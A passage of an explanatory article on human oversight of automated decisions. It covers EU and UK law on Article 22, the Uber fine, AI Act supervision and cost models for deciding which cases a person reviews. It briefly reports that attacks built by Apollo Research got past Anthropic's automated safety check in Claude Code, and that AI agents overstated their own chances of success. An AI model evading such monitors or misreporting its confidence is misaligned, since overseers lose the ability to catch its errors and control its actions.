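Article 22 is worded as a "right" not to be subject to automated decisions, which could be read as letting companies automate freely until somebody objected. The regulators read it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects, and the EU's Court of Justice later agreed.

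The meaning of "necessary" in the contract exception is still open to dispute. The regulators read it narrowly, so a company can't rely on the exception just because software is cheaper. But they accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may need to automate the first selection.

### When a score is the decision

Many companies buy a score from someone else, so the buyer and the seller can each deny having made an automated decision. For example, a lender can say that it receives the score and decides for itself, and the credit agency can say that it only calculates the score.

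The Court of Justice dealt with this problem in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). A lender had refused a loan to a woman in Germany after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and to delete data she believed was wrong. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that its customers made the decisions.

The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in the applicant's protection, because she could demand an explanation only from the lender, which usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

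The Court didn't say how much reliance is enough. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. A lender that often approves people with poor scores is in a different position, so a credit agency's legal duties can depend on how lenders use its scores. The same reasoning could apply to recruitment software in Europe if employers almost never interview applicants whom the software labels "low". Derek Mobley's case against Workday raises a similar question under US discrimination law.

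The Court has also strengthened the right to an explanation. A later case, C-203/22, began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. In February 2025, the Court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data. If the company believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must submit the information to a regulator or court, which decides what the person may see.

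### The Uber fine

On 17 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined Uber €824,990,000. Uber's systems had automatically suspended drivers' accounts for possible fraud or low customer ratings, according to the official summary in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. If ratings stayed low, the systems closed the account permanently. Drivers earned nothing through Uber while their accounts were suspended or closed.

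The AP found that Uber breached the GDPR from 2018 to 2022 by breaking its ban on fully automated decisions and by not telling drivers enough about them. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine. No court has yet given a final ruling.

The case began when 171 French drivers complained to a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which went to the French regulator, CNIL. The Dutch regulator, the AP, took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations, so the AP did not have to decide whether a brief human check would have been enough.

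Uber disputes part of this account. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never permanently closed those accounts without human review, and that it never automated permanent deactivation, Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also calls the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years, other reasons for deactivation, and temporary suspensions for suspected fraud.

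Some of the fraud cases clearly needed judgement. For example, Uber's systems looked for unnecessary detours, but a driver who takes a long route may be cheating the passenger or avoiding a closed road. A person could have asked the driver before cutting off his income.

Uber said that its staff took part in deactivating certain drivers for suspected fraud, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the company had not shown their involvement to be much more than symbolic.

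The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. The AP did not publish how much of the fine was for the automated decisions and how much was for the poor information. An appeal could reduce the fine. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines.

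### An attempt to loosen the ban

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. Most importantly, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision, so a lender would no longer have to show that using human underwriters was impractical.

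National governments, which negotiate EU laws through the Council, soon moved away from this. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi, which had opposed the proposal, welcomed the apparent removal of the Article 22 changes from a Council draft early that year.

The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that it had agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. The summary of that position in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes GDPR changes on matters such as scientific research, sensitive data in AI systems and the reporting of data breaches, but does not mention Article 22.

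Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has agreed on its position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The Commission's version of Article 22 could return in those talks, but that is less likely if governments no longer want it. Until the negotiators agree on a text, the existing Article 22 applies.

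### Supervision under the AI Act

Whereas Article 22 of the GDPR concerns individual decisions, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include selecting job applicants, assessing whether someone is creditworthy and deciding who gets public benefits. An agent that handles refunds is not normally classed as high-risk.

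Under Article 14, the system's design must enable the people who oversee it to do the following, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The organisation that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

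Laws rarely mention automation bias by name. But awareness of the bias may not achieve much if, as Green argues, even training doesn't remove it.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law exempts the police and border authorities in some cases.

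A lender could therefore satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act and still break Article 22 of the GDPR. Suppose a trained supervisor watches a screen of statistics while the software refuses 5,000 applicants. She can stop the system if the refusal rate suddenly doubles, so she is on the loop. But no person has considered any of the 5,000 applications, so the lender still needs an exception under Article 22 and has to provide human intervention to applicants who ask for it.

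These duties were due to start in August 2026. The EU postponed them in a separate law on AI, which the Council adopted on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

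### The UK allows most automated decisions

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Under the new articles, companies may generally make significant decisions by automated means alone if they provide safeguards. They no longer have to qualify for an exception first.

Under Article 22A, a decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, and solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

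Article 22B still restricts two kinds of automated decision. If a decision uses sensitive data, such as health records, the company needs either the person's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a contract or law that makes the decision necessary. A company also can't automate a significant decision if its legal ground for processing the data is a "recognised legitimate interest", meaning one of a list of purposes that Parliament has approved in advance.

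The safeguards in Article 22C require the company to tell people about the decision, let them comment on it, provide human intervention if they ask for it, and let them contest the outcome. The article sets no deadline for the human's answer and doesn't specify what the human must do.

Article 22D allows a government minister to add such details by regulation, with Parliament's approval. The minister can also declare that a certain kind of human involvement is or isn't meaningful. A future government could use this power to make the test stricter or to accept superficial reviews.

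The Act has different rules for the police. They can withhold the usual safeguards when, for example, informing a suspect would obstruct an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The suspect doesn't need to request the reconsideration and may not know about it.

The rules on automation don't apply to a decision by the intelligence services if a human merely had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. The ordinary test is stricter, and a company would fail it if its manager could have read a file but never opened it.

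### What counts as meaningful involvement

The ICO has proposed criteria for the ordinary test in its draft guidance. The person should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter it;
- have the training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks;
- take into account the data and other factors behind the decision.

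The ICO expects the reviewer to meet these criteria for every decision about a person, so spot checks aren't enough. If a shop checks one decision in fifty, nobody has considered the other forty-nine. The shop may still learn a lot about its agent's errors from the sample, but that doesn't change the legal status of the unchecked decisions.

Appeals happen after the decision, so a complaints desk can provide one of the required safeguards but can't make the original decision less automated. The ICO also wants companies to keep a record of what the reviewer did. Without one, a company would find it hard to prove that its managers read the applications they rejected.

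Profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, makes the test harder to pass. Under Article 22A, a company has to consider how far it reached the decision by profiling. A manager can easily check how often an employee clocked in late, but she has much less evidence to check a prediction by the software that the employee will probably resign.

The boundary of the UK test is also uncertain. A UK company would be taking a considerable risk if it cut off drivers' income by automatically closing the account of anyone whose average rating fell below 4.5. The company might cite the ICO's payment-card example and argue that a human set the rule. But a rating is an evaluation of the driver, and the Dutch regulator treated deactivation over low ratings as an automated decision.

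The ICO updated its guidance in March 2026 and has not yet published a final version. It is also preparing a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

On 8 October, the ICO asked for evidence by 20 November on how organisations manage AI agents. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO's most important point for subjective decisions is that companies should assess the whole workflow. An agent's small steps can add up to a significant decision, and human input at one step isn't necessarily meaningful.

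Suppose a landlord's AI agent collects an applicant's bank records, leaves out her freelance income as unreliable, estimates what she can afford and drafts a refusal. A manager then reads the draft and approves it. If he sees only the final estimate, he can't know that the agent left out that income, so he lacks the information that would give him a reason to use his authority to change the result.

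The ICO's suggestions include keeping logs that let an organisation reconstruct what an agent did, involving people at "critical moments", and giving each agent a registered owner in the organisation. These are its current expectations, and it may revise them after reading the responses.

### The United States

The US has no national equivalent of Article 22. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant its main reasons, but federal law doesn't entitle her to have a person reconsider the decision. The proposed SECURE Data Act would let people opt out of profiling that drives decisions about health care, housing or employment, according to PPC Land.

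California's privacy regulator finalised broader rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and companies must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions about lending, housing, education, work or health care. A decision falls outside the rules only if the person involved knows how to interpret the technology's output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is close to the ICO's.

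A company covered by the rules must notify people before it uses the technology on them and, if they ask, explain how it reached the decision. It must usually let them opt out too, but not if they can appeal to a human reviewer with the power to overturn the decision. Companies will probably prefer to offer appeals, because anyone could opt out in advance but only some of the people they refuse will appeal. The rules will do little for many borrowers, because California's privacy law exempts data that falls under the federal law on financial privacy.

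A law on high-risk AI that Colorado passed in 2024 would have let people appeal an adverse decision about something like a job or a loan, with human review if technically feasible. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect, so the 2024 text is an example of how to design such a right, not a guide to what companies in Colorado must do now.

### One loan refusal under two laws

Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of £5,000. The lender's software gets a score from a credit agency, examines her bank transactions and refuses her within a minute. Her credit file shows a missed payment that was her bank's mistake.

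| Question | In the EU | In the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a significant decision by software alone? | Yes | Yes |
| May the lender automate it? | Only if it is necessary for the contract, authorised by law or based on her explicit consent | Yes, unless one of the restrictions in Article 22B applies |
| What if the software uses payments that reveal an illness? | The lender needs explicit consent or a ground of substantial public interest | Broadly the same |
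| Can she have a person look at it? | Yes, if she asks | Yes, if she asks |
| Could the credit agency also be responsible? | Yes, if the lender draws strongly on its score | Unsettled, because UK courts can consider the SCHUFA ruling but don't have to follow it |

In the EU, the lender has to justify automating its decisions. If it can't show that an exception applies, every automatic refusal is unlawful, including those that nobody challenged, and a regulator could fine the lender, as the AP fined Uber. In the UK, the same refusals are lawful if the lender has the safeguards in place and observes the restrictions.

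The woman would notice little difference. In both places she can ask for a person, explain the missed payment and contest the refusal, but she has no right to the loan. The reviewer may correct the record and still refuse her because her income is too low.

The lender might try to avoid these rules by having an underwriter sign every refusal. If she signs 400 an hour, she has nine seconds for each, which isn't enough to read an application. Regulators in the EU and the UK would probably still treat the refusals as solely automated.

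A newer EU directive on consumer credit, which applies from 20 November 2026, gives applicants a right to human intervention whenever the lender's assessment involves automated processing, even if a person also took part. Under that directive, the woman wouldn't have to prove that the underwriter's signature was meaningless.

### Too strict or too weak?

Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that European regulators apply the GDPR far too broadly, making it a "law of everything", and would interpret any new exemption just as narrowly as existing ones. The argument is about the GDPR in general, but the contract exception in Article 22 illustrates the concern. A lender can't easily predict whether a regulator will agree that automation was "necessary", and it could face a very large fine if it guesses wrong.

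Human review also costs money. If a lender refuses 100,000 applicants a year and a proper review takes 15 minutes, reviewing every refusal would take 25,000 hours, or the work of about 15 full-time employees. If the lender reviews only on request, and 2% of refused applicants ask, it needs 500 hours. The lender would have to recover the cost of reviewing every refusal, perhaps by charging borrowers more.

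Human review might also make decisions worse. In a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, adding a person to an AI system that was more accurate than the person reduced accuracy on average. This is a good argument against requiring a person to approve every ordinary loan refusal. It is a weaker argument against review on request, because an applicant who contests a refusal can supply facts the software never had, such as proof that her bank made a mistake.

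The civil liberties group Liberties opposes looser EU rules on automated decisions and cites the Dutch welfare scandal as a warning. But officials did examine the claims that the model selected in that case, so a law that only requires a person to take part might not have prevented the harm.

Rights that depend on a request also do little for people who don't know about them. In a survey by the Dutch regulator, reported by PPC Land, nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them. Others will know about the right but lack the time or confidence to use it. The strongest argument for keeping the EU's ban is that a regulator can enforce it without waiting for each affected person to object.

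Enforcement is slow, however. The AP fined Uber in 2026 for conduct that began in 2018, and the appeal will add to the delay. The fine goes to the state, so drivers who lost income have to seek compensation separately. PersonalData.io, a group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action for them.

Neither set of rules does much about small decisions made in large numbers. If a retailer's agent wrongly refuses 10,000 customers £80 each, the customers lose £800,000 in total. Each loss is probably too small to count as a significant effect, so these rules may not entitle any of them to a human review.

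## How much human involvement should a given decision have?

The law sets a minimum level of human involvement, but for most small decisions it requires none. A retailer whose AI agent handles refunds therefore has to choose which cases a person should see. It can start by comparing the cost of a review with the losses the review prevents.

### When does it pay to review every case?

Suppose a clerk reviews each of the agent's decisions before the customer hears. The comparison needs six quantities:

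- p, the share of the agent's decisions that are wrong;
- L, the loss from each wrong decision;
- r, the share of wrong decisions that the clerk catches and corrects;
- f, the share of right decisions that she wrongly overturns;
- M, the loss from each right decision she overturns;
- c, the cost of one review, which is mostly her time.

Without review, the average loss per case is pL. With review, the retailer pays c every time. It still loses L on the errors she misses, which make up p(1 − r) of all cases, and it loses M on the right decisions she spoils, which make up (1 − p)f. Review therefore pays when

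pL > c + p(1 − r)L + (1 − p)fM

Subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves a simpler test:

p·r·L > c + (1 − p)·f·M

In an example with invented figures, a retailer's AI agent gets 2% of refund requests wrong, and each mistake costs €200, including complaints and lost business. Having a clerk review a decision costs €2. The clerk also overturns 1% of the agent's correct decisions, which costs €50 each time. The expected cost of review is therefore €2 + 0.98 × 0.01 × €50, or €2.49 per case.

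If the clerk catches 90% of the errors, the left-hand side is 0.02 × 0.9 × €200, or €3.60, so each review gains the retailer €1.11. If she catches only 13.6%, as the testers did in Anthropic's experiment, the left-hand side is €0.54, and each review loses €1.95. At that rate, reviewing everything would be worthwhile only if a mistake cost more than about €915. The 13.6% comes from a different task, spotting dangerous commands in a coding session, so refund clerks may do much better. If a mistake costs €200, they would have to catch at least 62% of errors to make reviewing everything worthwhile.

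Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives nearly the same test for software that reads invoices and bank statements. In that version, review pays when

q < 1 − r_H − c/L

where q is the chance that the software is right and r_H is the chance that the result is still wrong after review. The two tests agree if M equals L. Keeping M separate is useful for refunds, because it may cost the retailer much less to overturn a right refusal than to let a wrong one stand.

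The cost of a review also depends on how busy the reviewers are. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes the delay to other work in its model, so when reviewers are scarce, a case needs a higher risk of error to justify a review. If a backlog raised the retailer's cost from €2 to €4 per review, the right-hand side would be €4.49, and it would no longer be worth having a clerk review every case, even one who caught 90% of errors.

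The retailer can measure r and f by mixing decisions already known to be right or wrong into the clerk's work. It can estimate p by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases again, but the estimate may be too rough to show whether review is worthwhile. If they find eight errors in a sample of 400, the estimated rate is 2%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.9% to 3.9%. With the better clerk, review breaks even at about 1.4%, which is inside that range.

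### Sending only some cases to a person

The agent's errors probably aren't spread evenly, so the retailer could do better by reviewing only the doubtful cases. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for deciding when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an item. According to *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, the system should abstain when its expected loss from classifying the item is greater than the loss from abstaining.

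For the retailer, abstaining means sending the case to a clerk. If she never made mistakes, the retailer should send her every case where the agent's chance of error is above 1%, because the chance of error times €200 then exceeds €2. If she catches 90% of errors and overturns 1% of right decisions, the threshold is about 1.4%. If she catches only 13.6% of errors, the threshold rises to about 9%, because a poor reviewer is worth paying for only on very doubtful cases.

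Suppose 95 of every 100 requests are easy, with an error rate of 0.5%, and the other five are hard, with an error rate of 30.5%. The average error rate is still 2%, but the retailer's gain depends heavily on which requests the clerk sees.

| Result per 100 requests | Clerk catches 90% of errors | Clerk catches 13.6% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| She reviews all 100 | Gain of €111 | Loss of €195 |
| She reviews only the five hard ones | Gain of €263 | Gain of €30 |

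Even the weak clerk is worth paying if she reviews only the hard cases. The calculation assumes that she does equally well on easy and hard cases, and that the agent can tell which five are hard.

The threshold for review should also depend on the agent's proposed decision. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) studies a model that predicts when the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. The paper assumes that missing a dangerous day costs 100 times as much as an expert review, and a false alarm three times as much. If the expert is always right, they should review a "safe" prediction when its chance of error is above 1%, but a "dangerous" prediction only when it is above 33%. For the retailer, if a review costs €2, wrongly refusing a customer costs €200 and wrongly paying one costs €80, the thresholds would be 1% for refusals and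 2.5% for payments.

A company with a fixed number of reviewers has to rank cases. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) shows that reviewers get the most decisions right by checking the cases where the model's probability is closest to 50%. When some mistakes cost more than others, Yu and colleagues rank cases by how much money a review is expected to save. Reviewers should then check a case with a 10% chance of a €900 mistake before one with a 40% chance of a €20 mistake, even though the model is less certain about the second.

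Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every deferral, as if the human reviewer were equally good at every case. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) trains a model to predict both the answer and where the expert is better. If all errors are equally bad and there is no penalty for using the expert's time, the best policy is to defer when the expert's chance of being right on a case is at least as high as the model's probability for its preferred answer.

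For example, an agent may be 85% sure that a hospital letter is genuine, but it should defer to a clerk who can phone the hospital and would be right 95% of the time. If the agent is only 60% sure whether a customer will return to a shop, it should still make the decision itself if the clerk's guesses are right 55% of the time.

Training the two parts together also lets a model with limited capacity concentrate on the cases that experts find hard. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's image-recognition tests, with a simulated expert and only 2,000 training images, this raised the whole system's accuracy from 62.3% to 70.1%. The method needs records of the expert's decisions in cases with known answers, so a shop would have trouble using it on hospital refunds.

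More elaborate methods don't always perform better. On the salmon task, Yu and colleagues compared Chow's rule with a model trained on six kinds of warning signal. The trained model was slightly better at ranking errors, but Chow's rule cost less, at 0.416 review units per day against 0.567. Two versions of learning to defer cost more than 1.0, though both left the original predictor unchanged and so lacked the benefit of joint training. The comparison covers one river and uses invented costs, but it is a reason for a company to try the simple rule first.

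### When the machine is confidently wrong

All these rules need a good estimate of how likely the machine is to be wrong. If the refund agent rates the five hard cases as safe as the other 95, it sends none of them to the clerk, and the €263 gain disappears. If the retailer also uses the agent's estimates to calculate the overall error rate, it will believe the rate is 0.5% instead of 2% and wrongly conclude that reviewing every case would be a waste too.

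*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks. After an agent proposed a solution, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance that the solution was correct.

| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

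Newer models have replaced these three, and 100 coding tasks are a narrow test. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, another 2026 paper, found that GPT-5.1 erred in the same direction on all of the paper's five benchmarks.

Overconfidence alone would be fairly easy to fix. If the agent is right only 70% of the time when it says it is 95% sure, the retailer can adjust the number. Kaddour and colleagues almost eliminated the average gap between GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence and its success rate this way. But this correction doesn't change how the agent ranks cases, and the rankings were poor. If you picked one success and one failure at random, GPT-5.2-Codex's estimate would be higher for the success only 58% of the time. The figure was 55% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 51% for Gemini 3 Pro, where guessing would give 50%. A confidence threshold can't reliably separate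 good decisions from bad ones when both get similar scores.

Asking the second agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the solution was correct, helped somewhat. The share of failed solutions that it rated at 70% or higher fell from 72% to 45%. Estimates made before the agent saw any solution also tended to rank tasks better, though the differences could be due to chance. A shop could try both by having its agent rate a request's difficulty before drafting an answer, then having a second agent argue against the draft.

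Agreement between models was also a poor sign that their predictions were right. When the three models estimated their chances before starting, they agreed in 87% of tasks on whether the attempt would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Another approach is to send unfamiliar cases to a person, however confident the agent is. Yu and colleagues added a check that measures how far a case is from the training data. When they moved their salmon model to ten new river stations, the check flagged every case for review. Reviewing every case gave the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only if there were enough reviewers and they made no mistakes. The check detected that the rivers were new but did not show which predictions were wrong.

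Some companies use an AI reviewer to decide what to check. In *Counting the Bandages*, researchers told one, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that looking up a fact took three minutes and that missing an error would waste ten hours. Checking a whole draft took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile when the chance of an error was above 27/600, or 4.5%. The model mostly checked nothing below that rate and everything above it, which was roughly right. However, the researchers had told it the error rate, which a company usually doesn't know.

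### What counts as an error in a subjective decision?

The review test assumes that each decision is right or wrong. If five managers would pay the woman who was in hospital and five would refuse her, neither answer is an error. The retailer can't measure p or r for such cases, and f has no clear meaning, because a clerk who overturns one defensible answer may only be replacing it with another.

The agent's confidence is unlikely to reveal which cases people would disagree about. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (Yadav, 2026) tested a cheap commercial model on 142,658 online comments that people had rated as toxic or not. The model's confidence had almost no relation to how much the raters disagreed (a correlation of −0.04). When the model gave a comment a 97% chance of being toxic, on average only 49% of raters thought it was. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational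 Social Science* (2026) compared six models with five human judges of politeness, and none of the models was less confident where the judges disagreed more.

*Not Self-Decidable* (2026) found that different models gave firm but conflicting answers to contested questions about what an automated checker can verify, and that the same model sometimes reversed its answer when the researchers reworded the question. It concluded that a single model's own report shouldn't be used to decide which cases to hand off.

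Yadav found a partial remedy in having the audited model also answer narrower questions, such as whether a comment was an insult or a threat. When several of those answers were close, people tended to disagree about the comment (a correlation of 0.60). A refund agent could similarly estimate whether the illness prevented the return and whether an exception would be unfair to other customers. But the method helped only general-purpose models that were bad at detecting disagreement, and it depends on choosing questions that match what people disagree about.

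Yadav also found that the model's plain confidence was the better predictor of which automatic decisions would be costly. Disagreement and cost are therefore separate reasons to involve a person. A retailer might want someone to check a €900 refund even if nearly all managers agree about it, but it hardly matters who decides on a €5 voucher, even if managers are evenly split.

The calculation can account for disagreement by using the share of people who would have chosen differently. Yadav does this for toxic comments, and a retailer could do the same for late refunds. Let s be the share of its managers who would pay. Suppose the retailer counts refusing a deserving customer as a €40 loss and paying an undeserving one as a €20 loss. The expected cost is then €40 × s for refusing and €20 × (1 − s) for paying. If a clerk's decision costs €2, the agent should pay by itself only when more than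 90% of managers would pay, and refuse by itself only when fewer than 5% would.

This treats the clerk's answer as final, which Yadav describes as a shift of authority and not necessarily the discovery of a truth. If the clerk is just another manager with an opinion, sending her the case won't make the answer more accurate. It does give the retailer someone who can make an exception and take responsibility for it, and the retailer has to decide how much that is worth.

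It can estimate errors from two substitutes. The first is the number of appeals upheld. If the agent refuses 1,000 late requests, 30 customers appeal and clerks reverse 18 of the refusals, at least 1.8% of the refusals were doubtful. The true share could be much higher, because nobody reviewed the other 970. Appeals also don't show when the agent has been too generous, because customers never appeal those decisions.

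The second is a panel of managers, who decide a random sample of cases. Where they all disagree with the agent, the retailer can reasonably count an error. Where they disagree with each other, it should record the case as contested and look for the reason. Lonkar distinguishes four sources of disagreement, and each would call for a different remedy at the refund desk:

- One manager made a mistake, such as missing the hospital letter, and can correct it.
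- The evidence is unclear, perhaps because nobody can read the dates, so the shop should ask the customer.
- The records conflict, so someone has to find out which is right.
- The policy doesn't define "exceptional", so whoever owns the policy should decide what it means.

Only the last of these requires judging what the shop owes its customers. If a manager settles that once in the policy, clerks may not have to review hundreds of similar cases.

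### What an average can hide

Even where errors are clear, an unacceptable system can have an average loss that looks acceptable. The most obvious reason is that a trial can miss rare disasters. Suppose a fault makes the refund agent send €500,000 to the wrong account once in 50,000 cases. That adds €10 to the average loss per case, more than the €4 from all its ordinary mistakes. But a trial of 1,000 cases has a 98% chance of missing the fault, so the retailer would probably leave it out of the calculation.

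More generally, if n independent cases show no errors, the retailer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below η only when

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − η)

Showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 requires about 2,995 cases without an error. Lonkar warns that similar documents from one supplier shouldn't count as independent, since the software may get them all right or all wrong for the same reason.

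Combined scores can also hide a critical failure. Suppose a company rates two refund systems on ten equally weighted measures. The first is perfect on nine but always gets the amount wrong, so it scores 90%. The second scores 85% on every measure. The first has the higher average but should not be allowed to pay refunds. Lonkar would set a separate maximum error rate for each critical item, such as the amount and the customer's identity, and allow automation only if the system stays within every limit.

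Small losses can add up in a similar way. If an agent may give €50 in goodwill without approval, someone who finds a story that works can use it 400 times and take €20,000. Each payment looks reasonable to a clerk who sees only that one, like the discounts in Anthropic's office shop.

An average also doesn't show which customers the errors affect. An error rate of 2% could mean that the agent is wrong 2% of the time for every customer, or that it is always right about 96% of customers and wrong half the time about the 4% whose hospital letters are in another language. The retailer's expected loss is the same in both cases, but the second is much less fair.

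Adding a fair reviewer doesn't necessarily make errors more equal between groups. In a test on hate speech, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. The software alone wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often, by 23 percentage points. When it deferred to the expert based on confidence, the gap rose to 45 points. Their own method didn't significantly reduce the gap. A company should therefore measure errors by group in the final decisions, after human review, and not only in the software's output.

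### Matching safeguards to the decision

Human review is only one way to reduce losses, and others may be cheaper. If a safeguard cuts the cost of each mistake at the Dublin retailer from €200 to €100, a clerk who catches 90% of errors saves only €1.80 per case. Her review costs €2.49 per case, so reviewing every case is no longer worth the money.

When a single mistake could be very expensive, the best protection is a limit that the agent can't exceed. ITWeb points out that telling an agent to respect a spending limit does little good if the payment system lets it spend more. Safin and Balta use the term "tool fencing" for building the limit into the tool, so that a payment tool rejects any refund over, say, €100, whatever the agent has concluded.

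A model that checks another model is less dependable than a fixed limit. Claude Code's automated check should never approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. Even after Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research, a safety company, had built to defeat it. These attacks were unusually malicious, so 7% isn't the normal failure rate. No argument can change a fixed limit in the payment system, but such a limit also can't determine whether a customer deserves her €80.

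Small losses can add up, so their total needs a cap, both for each customer and for the agent as a whole. When the agent reaches its daily cap, it should hold further requests for a person instead of refusing them. Otherwise, if fraud uses up the cap in the morning, the agent will refuse honest customers who write in the evening.

Delaying steps that are hard to undo gives people time to notice a mistake. Safin and Balta recommend having the agent write a pending record first, which someone can discard before it becomes final. A company could also warn a customer a week before closing her account. Delay can hurt someone who needs the money, so it suits account closures better than small refunds. According to ITWeb, if a payment request times out, the agent should check whether the money has already gone before trying again.

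Random sampling is the best protection against errors that nobody expects, because it includes cases the agent was confident about. An appeal to a person works best when the customer knows something the company doesn't, such as why a letter has the wrong date. To make appeals useful, the retailer should include in every refusal a link to a person who can change the result.

People who review a decision before it takes effect can have different amounts of control over it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a person who can only stop the machine, one who makes a choice at the end, and one who contributes throughout. At the refund desk, the first could only block a draft refusal, the second could choose between a refund, store credit and a refusal, and the third could tell the agent which evidence to seek and how much weight to give it.

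Chiodo and colleagues argue that having a person contribute throughout has the greatest potential for safety and makes the process easier to explain. However, it also makes it harder to tell whether the person or the machine was responsible for the result. Their argument is theoretical, and this much involvement would be expensive for a decision about an €80 jacket. Letting the clerk choose between several outcomes costs little more than asking her to approve one.

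Like Green, they warn that the person in the loop may take the blame for a badly designed system. To prevent this, a company can name an owner who approves what the agent may do, sets values such as L and M, and can suspend the agent. ITWeb suggests testing this arrangement before launch by working through a failure, such as a customer challenging a decision. The test should establish who would investigate and who could authorise the remedy.

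The owner can then give the agent more authority as results come in. Safin and Balta describe a public body whose AI system sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. At first, an expert had to approve each email. As accuracy improved, the organisation dropped that step and sent only low-confidence items to an expert. A misdirected email was easy to correct because a person received it. Safin and Balta publish no error rates, so it is hard to judge whether the change came at the right time.

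The owner should expand the agent's authority separately for each type of case, as in Utah's plan to have doctors review the first 250 prescription renewals in each drug class. Ten thousand correct refunds for faulty zips don't show that the agent can judge a request involving a hospital stay. The owner should reduce the agent's authority when the company changes the model or the policy, since the earlier results may no longer apply.

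The table suggests how a company could combine these safeguards for five decisions, where the law allows it.

| Decision | What matters most | Who decides | Other safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refund on day 12 | The rule settles it, and the loss is small | The agent | Payment limit, daily cap and random sample |
| A late refund after a hospital stay | Managers may disagree, and a refused customer may not complain | The agent if the policy clearly says to pay, otherwise a clerk | Several outcomes for the clerk to choose from, and a panel for a sample of cases |
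| An online loan refusal | Mostly a prediction, but serious for the applicant | Software, with an underwriter for cases near the cut-off | A person on request who can correct the record, and error rates by group |
| The rejection of a job applicant | Very open, and the employer rarely discovers a mistake | Software for yes-or-no requirements, and a recruiter for everyone else she can properly consider | A random sample of any low scores that software rejects, and a way to contest the result |
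| A refusal to pay for nursing care | Doctors may disagree, and the harm may be permanent | A clinician who forms her own view before seeing the software's | No targets for agreeing with the software, a fast appeal, and a second clinician for a sample of refusals |

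## Should some decisions stay with people even if machines make them well?

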